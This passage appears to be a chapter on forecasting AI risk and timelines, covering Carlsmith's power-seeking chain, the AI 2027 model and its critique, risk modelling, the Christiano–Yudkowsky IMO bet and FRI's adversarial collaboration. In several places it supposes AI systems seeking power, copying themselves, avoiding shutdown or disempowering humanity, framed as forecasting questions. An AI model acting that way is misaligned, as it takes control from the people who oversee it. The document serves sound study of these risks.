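The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2021, also for Open Philanthropy. He wanted the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he divided the path into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation (65 percent).
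2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to make systems that act as intended than to make ones that don't but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the faulty systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

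The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10 percent. Reviewers of his report who gave their own probabilities for the same six steps got totals from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent.

Critics say such chains push estimates down. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied. His most likely mistake was treating the stages as more independent than they were. A candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

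Caution about each step can distort an estimate just as much. If a disaster requires six steps and the right figure for each is 90 percent, the chance of disaster is 53 percent. A forecaster who finds 90 percent too bold and writes down 80 each time gets 26 percent, half as much, although no single answer was far off. She could instead list six steps needed for a good outcome, such as researchers finding a way to make AI safe, every leading company using it, and nobody stealing a dangerous system. If she gives each of these 80 percent, there is a 26 percent chance that all goes well and a 74 percent chance that it doesn't. Her estimate of the risk nearly triples because she listed the steps to safety instead of the steps to disaster.

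An outcome that really does need many things to happen is still less likely for that reason. titotal notes that ignoring the stages would have led people to overrate earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led briefly and then faded. The remedy is to get the conditional probabilities right, which takes some imagination. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, the forecaster has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done enormous damage while seeking power. People's precautions have failed there at least once, so she should expect them to be worse than they look today. She should also ask whether a catastrophe could skip a step, because a single chain of steps leaves out every other route.

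One way to check a risk estimate made by multiplying steps is to compare it with a direct estimate of the whole risk. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay, the health economist Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed the invention of AGI. Their average answers to the six steps multiply to 18.7 percent, while their average direct estimate was 23.2 percent. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Multiplying the steps gave a lower figure both times, as critics of the method would predict, but the gap was small compared with the differences between individual forecasters.

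### Do averages mislead?

Froolow argues that people differ so much about each step that multiplying their average answers hides what they jointly believe. Froolow instead took one respondent's answer to the first step, a randomly chosen respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 percent, while roughly one in twenty was 50 percent or more. A single low answer makes the result low, because no other step can be higher than 100 percent. For example, four steps at 60 percent, one at 10 percent and one at 100 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent.

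Froolow's headline figure of 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. This kind of average multiplies the odds together and takes a root, instead of adding and dividing as an ordinary average does. Critics objected that it is the wrong average for a forecast. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent or 50 percent. The overall probability of catastrophe is then the ordinary average of the two, about 25 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3 percent, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would lose heavily. The ordinary average of Froolow's 5,000 results is about 9.6 percent. Froolow thought there was a reasonable case for either average and that the spread of the results mattered more than both.

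A second objection is to mixing different people's answers. If an optimist gives every step 10 percent and a pessimist gives every step 99 percent, their totals are one in a million and 94 percent. Someone who trusts them equally should say about 47 percent. If she instead picks each step's answer at random from one of the two, the average total is under 3 percent, because almost every mixture includes some of the optimist's low answers. Such a mixture also represents a view that neither person holds. The two presumably disagree about something general, such as how well people cope with new dangers, and whoever is right about that is probably right at every step.

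Froolow conceded that this was the essay's greatest weakness and tested it by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The ordinary average rose to about 17 percent and the geometric average to 2.3 percent, so mixing answers from different respondents had cut the ordinary average by nearly half. The 1.6 percent isn't reliable as starting odds.

The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. The self-described experts gave answers close to everyone else's on most steps, but differed sharply on whether an AI system that had acquired some power would go on to disempower humanity. The whole group put the probability at 57 percent, and the experts put it at 76 percent. Froolow attributes almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates to that step.

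### From assumptions to dates

Chains usually give the probability that something ever happens, or happens by a fixed year. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* instead tries to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is a system that does the work of an AI company's best programmers, but faster and more cheaply.

One of its two methods extends the trend in AI time horizons, which the research organisation METR has tracked. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecaster chooses values for the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other method estimates when AI will reach a top score on a test of AI research skills, then adds time for each remaining gap between the test and real work, such as handling large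 bodies of code. Both methods account for AI speeding up research along the way. A program then draws a value for each uncertain input from a range the forecaster considers plausible and calculates a date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the resulting spread of dates is the forecast.

The result depends heavily on how the doubling time changes. If every doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 50 months and twenty take 100. The original model also allowed each doubling to take 10 percent less time than the last. Starting from five months, ten doublings then take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. The total stays below 50 months no matter how many doublings are added, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years.

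Twenty doublings produce a horizon about a thousand times longer than ten do. If two forecasters disagreed by that factor about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, their dates would be only 11 months apart under the accelerating version and more than four years apart under steady doubling.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) mainly criticizes this accelerating curve. Titotal is a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI, but the program is only about 300 lines long, so he could examine its assumptions one by one. He argues that the reasons given for the curve don't support it, that it fits past data badly, and that the model gives no range for some of the most important inputs. He thinks a model should have either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it.

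The forecasters had argued that progress would accelerate. People can carry on with a project for years, so at some point an AI system that has learned to work on long tasks should be able to handle tasks of any length, and later doublings should be easier than early ones. This is a reasonable argument that the doubling time will shrink, but it doesn't show that it will shrink by 10 percent each time or that it has already started to, and the dates depend on both assumptions.

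Other readers defended parts of the model or the practice of modelling. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* largely accepts the critique, and its writer had already run the program with the chance of accelerating growth set to almost zero. The forecasters defended their model as the least bad one available, and said that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let other people improve on it.

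Lifland had revised the model on June 8, 2025, shortly before the critique appeared. According to titotal, the revision addressed some of his objections, but most still applied. In December 2025 the team released a more thorough replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI in the years before then.

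The forecasters are right that an explicit model is better than a hidden one, since titotal could criticise this one only because he could read its code. But calling it "least bad" only compares it with other models. If no model of AI progress is good enough, a forecaster may do better to treat the dates as a rough guide and base her starting odds mostly on other sources. The forecast also shifted by three years within nine months, largely because the forecasters rethought the model, which shows how little the first version's spread of dates reflected the chance that the model itself was wrong.

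### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this in 2010. They had in mind physicists' arguments that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. Such an argument can give a tiny probability of disaster, but the probability holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

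where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound.

Suppose analysts carefully estimate that a new AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator is 99 percent confident in their analysis, but if it is mistaken, she would put the chance at one in a thousand. Her overall estimate is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong, so refining the one-in-a-million estimate could hardly lower the total. If she were 99.9 percent confident, the total would be about 2 in a million, and half of it would still come from the chance of a mistake.

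The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose a timelines model gives a 50 percent chance of strong AGI by the end of 2030. A forecaster thinks the model has a 40 percent chance of being basically sound, and without it she would say 20 percent. Her estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 32 percent, which turns even odds into roughly 1 to 2. Whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate depends on what she would believe without the model. If she finds a flaw in an argument for early AGI, that is a reason to return to what she believed before the argument, but it isn't evidence that AGI will come late.

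Confident experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be in that case, so anyone who applies the correction has to guess both numbers. They are right, and the regulator did guess both. But leaving the correction out amounts to guessing that the chance of a mistake is zero, which is a worse guess than 1 percent.

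### What risk modellers can estimate so far

Since 2025 several groups have tried to model AI risk the way engineers model risk in nuclear power and aviation. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers have mostly studied scenarios and probabilities separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues combine them in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They choose a scenario, break it into quantities that someone can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick measures of AI ability, such as test scores, and estimate how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, they combine these estimates into a result such as an X percent chance of more than $Y in yearly damage from cyberattacks.

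The expected damage from cyberattacks depends mainly on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt works and the damage if it does. Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI lets each criminal make 12 attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $36 million. These two modest improvements nearly double the harm, and anyone who doubts the result can point to the number they think is wrong.

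In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this type. For one model, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and then gave new ones. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without AI. The human experts disagreed more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts were more confident than the human experts and tended to predict less additional harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

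For dangers with even less data, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues ask assessors for broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, and require them to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each one (*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). Bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures, but they leave the odds between two scenarios imprecise. If one scenario has a probability between 1 and 10 percent and another between 0.1 and 1 percent, the first could be anywhere from equally likely to 100 times as likely.

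Jackson and colleagues list several current limitations of the new models. Most of the models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each have a 10 percent chance of success, both succeed 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Silver's stages had the same problem. Modelling the connections is laborious, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Most of the models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

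The models also cover only selected scenarios, so their combined total is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the whole risk. The gaps may be uneven, because security researchers have a detailed public catalogue of the steps in a cyberattack, but Jackson and colleagues know of nothing equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. If modellers count most of the ways that misuse could happen and only a few of the ways that people could lose control, misuse will look more likely than it should.

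Nobody can test the models against past catastrophes either, the way an insurer tests a flood model against flood records. Modellers can still check how much the result changes when they vary an input. They can also build several models on different assumptions and see whether the results agree, although agreement means little if the models contain the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may disagree widely about the yearly damage and still rank precautions in the same order, which may be all a government needs to choose among those precautions.

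Starting odds are hardest to find for loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about how likely it is, and proposes that researchers try to estimate how often each of the most promising methods of controlling AI would work. Such estimates would help with steps like Carlsmith's fifth, where Froolow's experts and non-experts differed most. They would help little with gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control without any method having failed.

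## Which observations would tell the scenarios apart?

Whatever starting odds a forecaster settles on, she should change them as evidence comes in. How far she changes them depends on how differently the two scenarios predicted that evidence:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

The woman who gave gradual diffusion 60 percent and rapid acceleration 20 percent can see why this works by picturing 100 possible futures, 60 of them gradual and 20 rapid. Suppose an AI company announces by the end of 2028 that AI has doubled the speed of its research, and outside auditors confirm it. She expects this in half of the rapid futures and a tenth of the gradual ones, or 10 rapid and 6 gradual. If it happens, she can cross out every future in which it doesn't, and her odds of gradual against rapid fall from 60:20 to 6:10. The formula gives the same answer, because her original odds of 3 times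 the likelihood ratio of 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5) is 0.6.

If 2028 ends with no such announcement, 54 gradual futures and 10 rapid ones remain, so her odds in favor of the gradual scenario rise to 5.4 to 1. Her odds change by a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of 5 if the announcement had come, because she had expected half of the rapid futures to lack the announcement as well.

A result that both scenarios made equally likely, like the exam in the earlier example, doesn't change her odds. If such a result astonishes both sides, both should doubt their picture of AI, but the odds between the two scenarios stay the same.

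### Evidence that fits everything

Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA for decades, built a method for intelligence analysts on the same idea. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to decide which of several hypotheses is more likely. For example, a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

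Heuer thought that analysts tend to pick the most plausible hypothesis and collect evidence that fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits the alternatives. In his method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They check each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and drop any that fits them all. They then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

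A forecaster can fill in such a table for AI before any of the evidence exists, using probabilities instead of Heuer's marks for "consistent" and "inconsistent". The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Possible observation by the end of 2028 | Probability under gradual diffusion | Probability under rapid acceleration | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a very difficult new exam | 90% | 90% | 1 |
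| Most large companies still check nearly all the work of their AI agents | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Auditors confirm that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| An AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI | 1% | 8% | 0.125 |

The bottom row would move her odds the most, although she thinks it unlikely under both scenarios. An analyst using Heuer's marks would probably call it inconsistent with both, and the two marks would cancel out. The marks also don't distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from a ratio of 25, and adding them up leaves out the starting odds.

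Experiments on Heuer's method have been disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known answer. The analysts had to judge from a list of characteristics how likely a person was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. Some had just been trained in Heuer's method and used it. They judged the usefulness of each piece of information better than the others did, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a related paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the evidence was mixed on whether the method reduced their bias towards what they already believed. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) had found that it reduced this bias only in people with no professional experience in intelligence analysis.

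These results are stronger evidence against using the table to reach a conclusion than against diagnosticity itself. The trained analysts could tell which information mattered but still combined it badly. Mandel and colleagues reduced the error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts.

### A bet on a mathematics contest

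Even people who disagree strongly find it hard to identify observations with a ratio far from 1. In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through growth that would show up in ordinary statistics well before it became very fast. Yudkowsky expected things to continue more or less as usual until AI's abilities suddenly jumped.

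Yudkowsky and Christiano found very few observations that would tell their scenarios apart. Yudkowsky thought this was because both of them would forecast the next few years by extending current trends, so their predictions would differ only near the end. They also focused on different evidence. Christiano offered bets on investment, revenue and test scores, while Yudkowsky cared more about whether AI could do something new than about who made money from it. Yudkowsky also had few confident predictions. He said it would be very difficult to name an event that he thought was 75 percent likely within five years and that Christiano thought was only 25 percent likely.

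Yudkowsky suggested some events that he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect this either until after people had faced the main danger. They did disagree about whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. But this was a poor bet for Yudkowsky to take, because he could hardly win it before the world was ending.

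The one clear-cut disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. Yudkowsky gave an AI at least a 16 percent chance of being good enough for a gold medal by the end of 2025, about twice the Metaculus forecasting site's estimate at the time. Christiano started below 4 percent. After reviewing ten past contests, he saw that in some years a machine could win gold without solving the hardest problems, and he doubled his figure. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, records their final positions as under 8 percent for Christiano and over 16 percent for Yudkowsky.

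If Christiano's probability was exactly 8 percent and Yudkowsky's exactly 16 percent, a gold medal has a likelihood ratio of 0.16 / 0.08, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, where a bit is a factor of two. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or roughly an eighth of a bit. This is weaker evidence because both men expected no medal.

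In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's coordinators graded the answers. OpenAI announced a gold-level result the same month, from an experimental model it had tested under the contestants' rules (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

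Someone who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, and someone who had favoured Christiano by 3:1 could now favour him by 3:2. These odds compare the forecasters rather than the scenarios, but Christiano had also written down how a medal would change his own beliefs about AI. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second multiplies them by about 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1. He was in effect treating a medal as about twice as likely if AI moves fast as if it doesn't.

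Doubling one man's weight relative to the other's is probably too large an update for anyone else. Both men had spent a few hours at most on the question, so the bet partly tested how well each had guessed about a field he didn't work in. One commenter on the post would have changed their relative weights by only about 5 percent. Christiano agreed that a factor of two was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote. He had also warned that the bet had little bearing on whether trends in AI continue smoothly, because automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extend. Another commenter put the chance of gold at 30 percent, higher than either man had, and one told Christiano that most people in deep learning would go above 16 percent.

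The AI systems were also lucky with the problems. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The ratings run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the hardest. The AI systems solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 and failed the one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had included so many problems rated 25 or below. Google had already announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, so Epoch AI concluded that the medals mostly showed greater reliability.

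Christiano called a medal significant evidence and Epoch AI called it nearly uninformative, but they were starting from different dates. Between February 2022 and July 2025 there was a lot of news about AI and mathematics, including a silver-medal score by Google's systems in 2024. Months before the 2025 contest, the probability in Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had at times passed 80 percent. If by then the faster view implied an 85 percent chance of gold and the slower view 75 percent, the medal itself favored the faster view by a factor of only about 1.1. The rest of the factor of two came from the earlier news, most of which anyone following it had already taken into account.

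The medal should move the odds between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* even less. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI does very well on tests, so a high contest score is roughly what they would expect. A likelihood ratio above 1.5 in favour of rapid acceleration would be hard to defend. Even at 1.5, the woman's odds of 3 to 1 for gradual diffusion would only fall to 2 to 1.

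### Counting evidence twice and explaining it afterwards

The results from Google and OpenAI look like two pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of two, which would make four together. But the two systems solved the same five problems, in a year when those problems were unusually manageable, with similar methods. For two observations A and B, the correct calculation is

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B given A.

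Once Google had a gold medal, supporters of either scenario might have given OpenAI, say, an 80 percent chance of matching it. The likelihood ratio for the second medal is then 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, so the two medals together still shift the odds between the scenarios by a factor of two.

The error from treating related results as independent grows quickly with the number of results. Suppose a new model beats the previous record on ten tests, and each record on its own is 1.5 times as likely under rapid acceleration as without it. Multiplying all ten gives a factor of about 58, enough to turn odds of 3 to 1 against rapid acceleration into 19 to 1 in favour. If the ten records all reflect one improvement in general ability, the true factor could be close to 1.5. The forecaster should ask how likely each new result is under each scenario, given the earlier results.

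A different error comes from deciding what a scenario predicted after seeing the result. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), a psychologist, described a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked people how likely each of four outcomes had been. When he told people that a particular outcome had happened, they rated it as more likely than others did, even if he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Supporters of a scenario can similarly believe, sincerely, that it predicted whatever has just happened.

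Yudkowsky worried about this before agreeing to the bet. He asked whether, if AI won a gold medal early, Christiano would point out that researchers had been using small models and say that of course a much larger one could do it. Christiano worried about his own judgment too. He said he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view, and that betting in advance would correct for his hindsight and his inability to work out what Yudkowsky would have said.

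Stating probabilities in advance helps because the probabilities of all the possible results under a scenario must add up to 100 percent. Otherwise, a supporter of rapid acceleration could explain a gold medal as the start of an explosion and a failure by saying that breakthroughs arrive without warning. If she has to give the medal 80 percent to get full credit for it, she has only 20 percent left for everything else, so a failure would count against her scenario.

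Christiano and Yudkowsky also had to settle which results would count. Christiano said in advance that a bronze or silver medal wouldn't count in Yudkowsky's favor unless Yudkowsky had predicted it, so the 2024 silver didn't change the score. In early 2025, traders on Manifold argued over whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone, because he had meant a system built before the contest it entered.

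Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He defined this as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 Google's system solved problem 6, but it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and it went unsolved. No AI solved the hardest problem in 2025 either. Yudkowsky never gave a number for this question, so the result has no likelihood ratio and can't restore any of the credit that Christiano lost.

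### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised a more systematic search for predictions that would separate two views. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle it. The 22 participants disagreed greatly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

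The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts had proved highly accurate. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

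The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public having begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024; published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025) reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

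The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Most would have an answer by 2030. FRI judged the cruxes by two measures. The value of information is how much a person can expect the answer to change her own belief. The value of discrimination is how much two people can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their beliefs (a convergent crux) or widen it (a divergent crux).

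FRI illustrates the value of information with a concerned participant who gives existential catastrophe a 25 percent chance. He identifies a crux, an event that would reassure him, and gives it a 20 percent chance. If it happens, his estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, his estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Nobody should expect learning an answer to make them more worried on average, because anyone who did should be more worried already.

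Each likelihood ratio is his odds of catastrophe given the observation, divided by his overall odds. His overall probability of 25 percent gives odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333. If the crux occurs, his probability is 6.2 percent and the odds are 0.062 / 0.938, or 0.066, so the likelihood ratio is 0.066 / 0.333, about 0.2. If it doesn't occur, his probability is 29.7 percent and the odds are 0.297 / 0.703, or 0.422, so the ratio is about 1.27. Since he gives the crux a 20 percent chance, he expects it in 5 percent of the futures that end in catastrophe (0.2 × 0.062 / 0.25) and in 25 percent of those that don't (0.2 × 0.938 / 0.75).

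A crux that can cut his odds to a fifth sounds powerful, but he thinks it will probably not happen, and then he learns little. FRI compares such a question with an oracle who simply says whether the catastrophe will occur. For this comparison it needs a measure of uncertainty, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even chance. The concerned participant's entropy is 0.811 now. It would be 0.335 if the crux happened and 0.878 if it didn't, for an average of 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or about 0.769. The crux would therefore remove about 0.04 on average, around 5 percent of the 0.811 that the oracle would remove. At least half of the participants in each group found a question that would remove 5 to 10 percent as much uncertainty as the oracle.

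In FRI's matching example for a sceptic, she puts the risk at 1 percent and also thinks an alarming crux is 20 percent likely. Her estimate would rise to 3.37 percent if the crux occurred and fall to 0.41 percent if it didn't. The likelihood ratios are about 3.5 and 0.4. Even after more than tripling, her estimate would be far below the concerned group's, so a question can be very informative for each person and do little to bring their estimates closer together.

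The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

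The arithmetic of expected beliefs shows why the number is so small. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, and neither answer would change which of them has the higher forecast, the average gap between them after the answer equals the gap today. To come closer on average, they generally need to disagree about the crux itself. Suppose a man gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and a woman gives it 1 percent. He thinks testers have a 50 percent chance of finding the dangerous abilities, and she thinks they have a 10 percent chance. If the testers find them, he will go to 30 percent and she to 5.5, a gap of 24.5 points. If they don't, he will go to 20 and she to 0.5, a gap of 19.5. If we take the chance of a find to be 30 percent, midway between their forecasts, the average gap is 21 points. Today's gap is 24, so the value of discrimination is 3 points. The gap narrows only if the testers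 find nothing, mostly because his forecast falls.

The two groups had few large disagreements of this kind about the years before 2030. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. The groups also nearly agreed about powerful AI, which FRI defined as outperforming people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave it a 90 percent chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88 percent. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the record of what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. No observation due by 2030 does much to settle which of those starting points is right.

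The concerned group and the sceptics also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics, who said real demonstrations would. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That could be reasonable, since respected colleagues may know something new, but it could also keep a whole group from changing its view because each member is waiting for the others.

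Other adversarial collaborations have ended similarly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 of them, mostly in psychology. The scholars rarely gave up their theories, but many learned more about when each theory held. Nobody from a project that broke down replied, so the results probably make these collaborations look more successful than they are.

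FRI chose its 22 participants for their extreme disagreement, so the study can't show how the many experts with intermediate views would respond to the same arguments. It also can't separate the effects of expertise from those of temperament or social circle, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were. The study is reasonably good evidence that informed people can understand each other's arguments and discuss them for weeks without resolving most of their disagreement. The 5 percent figure is less reliable, since it depends on how a few people predicted they would react to events that hadn't happened.

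### Looking for better questions

The participants may not have found the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested another way to find them. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that lead towards a final outcome, with a number on each branch for how much that event would raise or lower the chance of what follows. The final outcome here was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and they defined extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000 people.

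The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs, or restricted their movement, with a threshold for each. Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, taking about a minute on each, and spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Later they rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold for comparison.

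Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference that large would appear by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. For questions about 2050 to 2070, the factor was eleven, but the ratings varied too much to rule out chance.

Even with a ninefold advantage, the average interview question for 2030 gave the superforecasters only about 1.2 percent of what an oracle would. The best popular question gave them about 0.3 percent. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Most of the interview questions had survived an earlier round of selection, partly by the same eight people, while the popular questions were included because many people had answered them, and forecasting sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction.

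One superforecaster also had a large effect on the results. The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life had the highest average for 2030, at 3.55 percent of an oracle. This forecaster thought that outcome only 0.5 percent likely, but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened, which gave the question a score of 25 percent for that person. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. Without the unusual answer, the overall advantage of the interview questions would shrink from about nine times to six. McCaslin and colleagues kept it because one unusual answer among eight may represent a real minority among forecasters. That is a fair reason, but eight people are too few to show how large that minority is.

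The study therefore supports asking experts what would change their minds instead of relying on popular questions. It doesn't show which question is best. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and for every question at least one person learned little or nothing from the answer. The experts and superforecasters both ranked the shutting-out question first for 2030, but they again differed in the evidence they preferred overall. The experts got the most information from whether anyone would have built a safe AGI by 2070, a question the superforecasters rated low.

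Questions that are good for judging extinction may be poor for judging speed, and vice versa. The audited claim about research in the earlier table would help distinguish rapid acceleration from gradual diffusion, but someone who thinks that even very capable AI is harmless would learn almost nothing from it about extinction. A forecaster has to choose which probability she wants to estimate before she looks for questions whose answers would change it.

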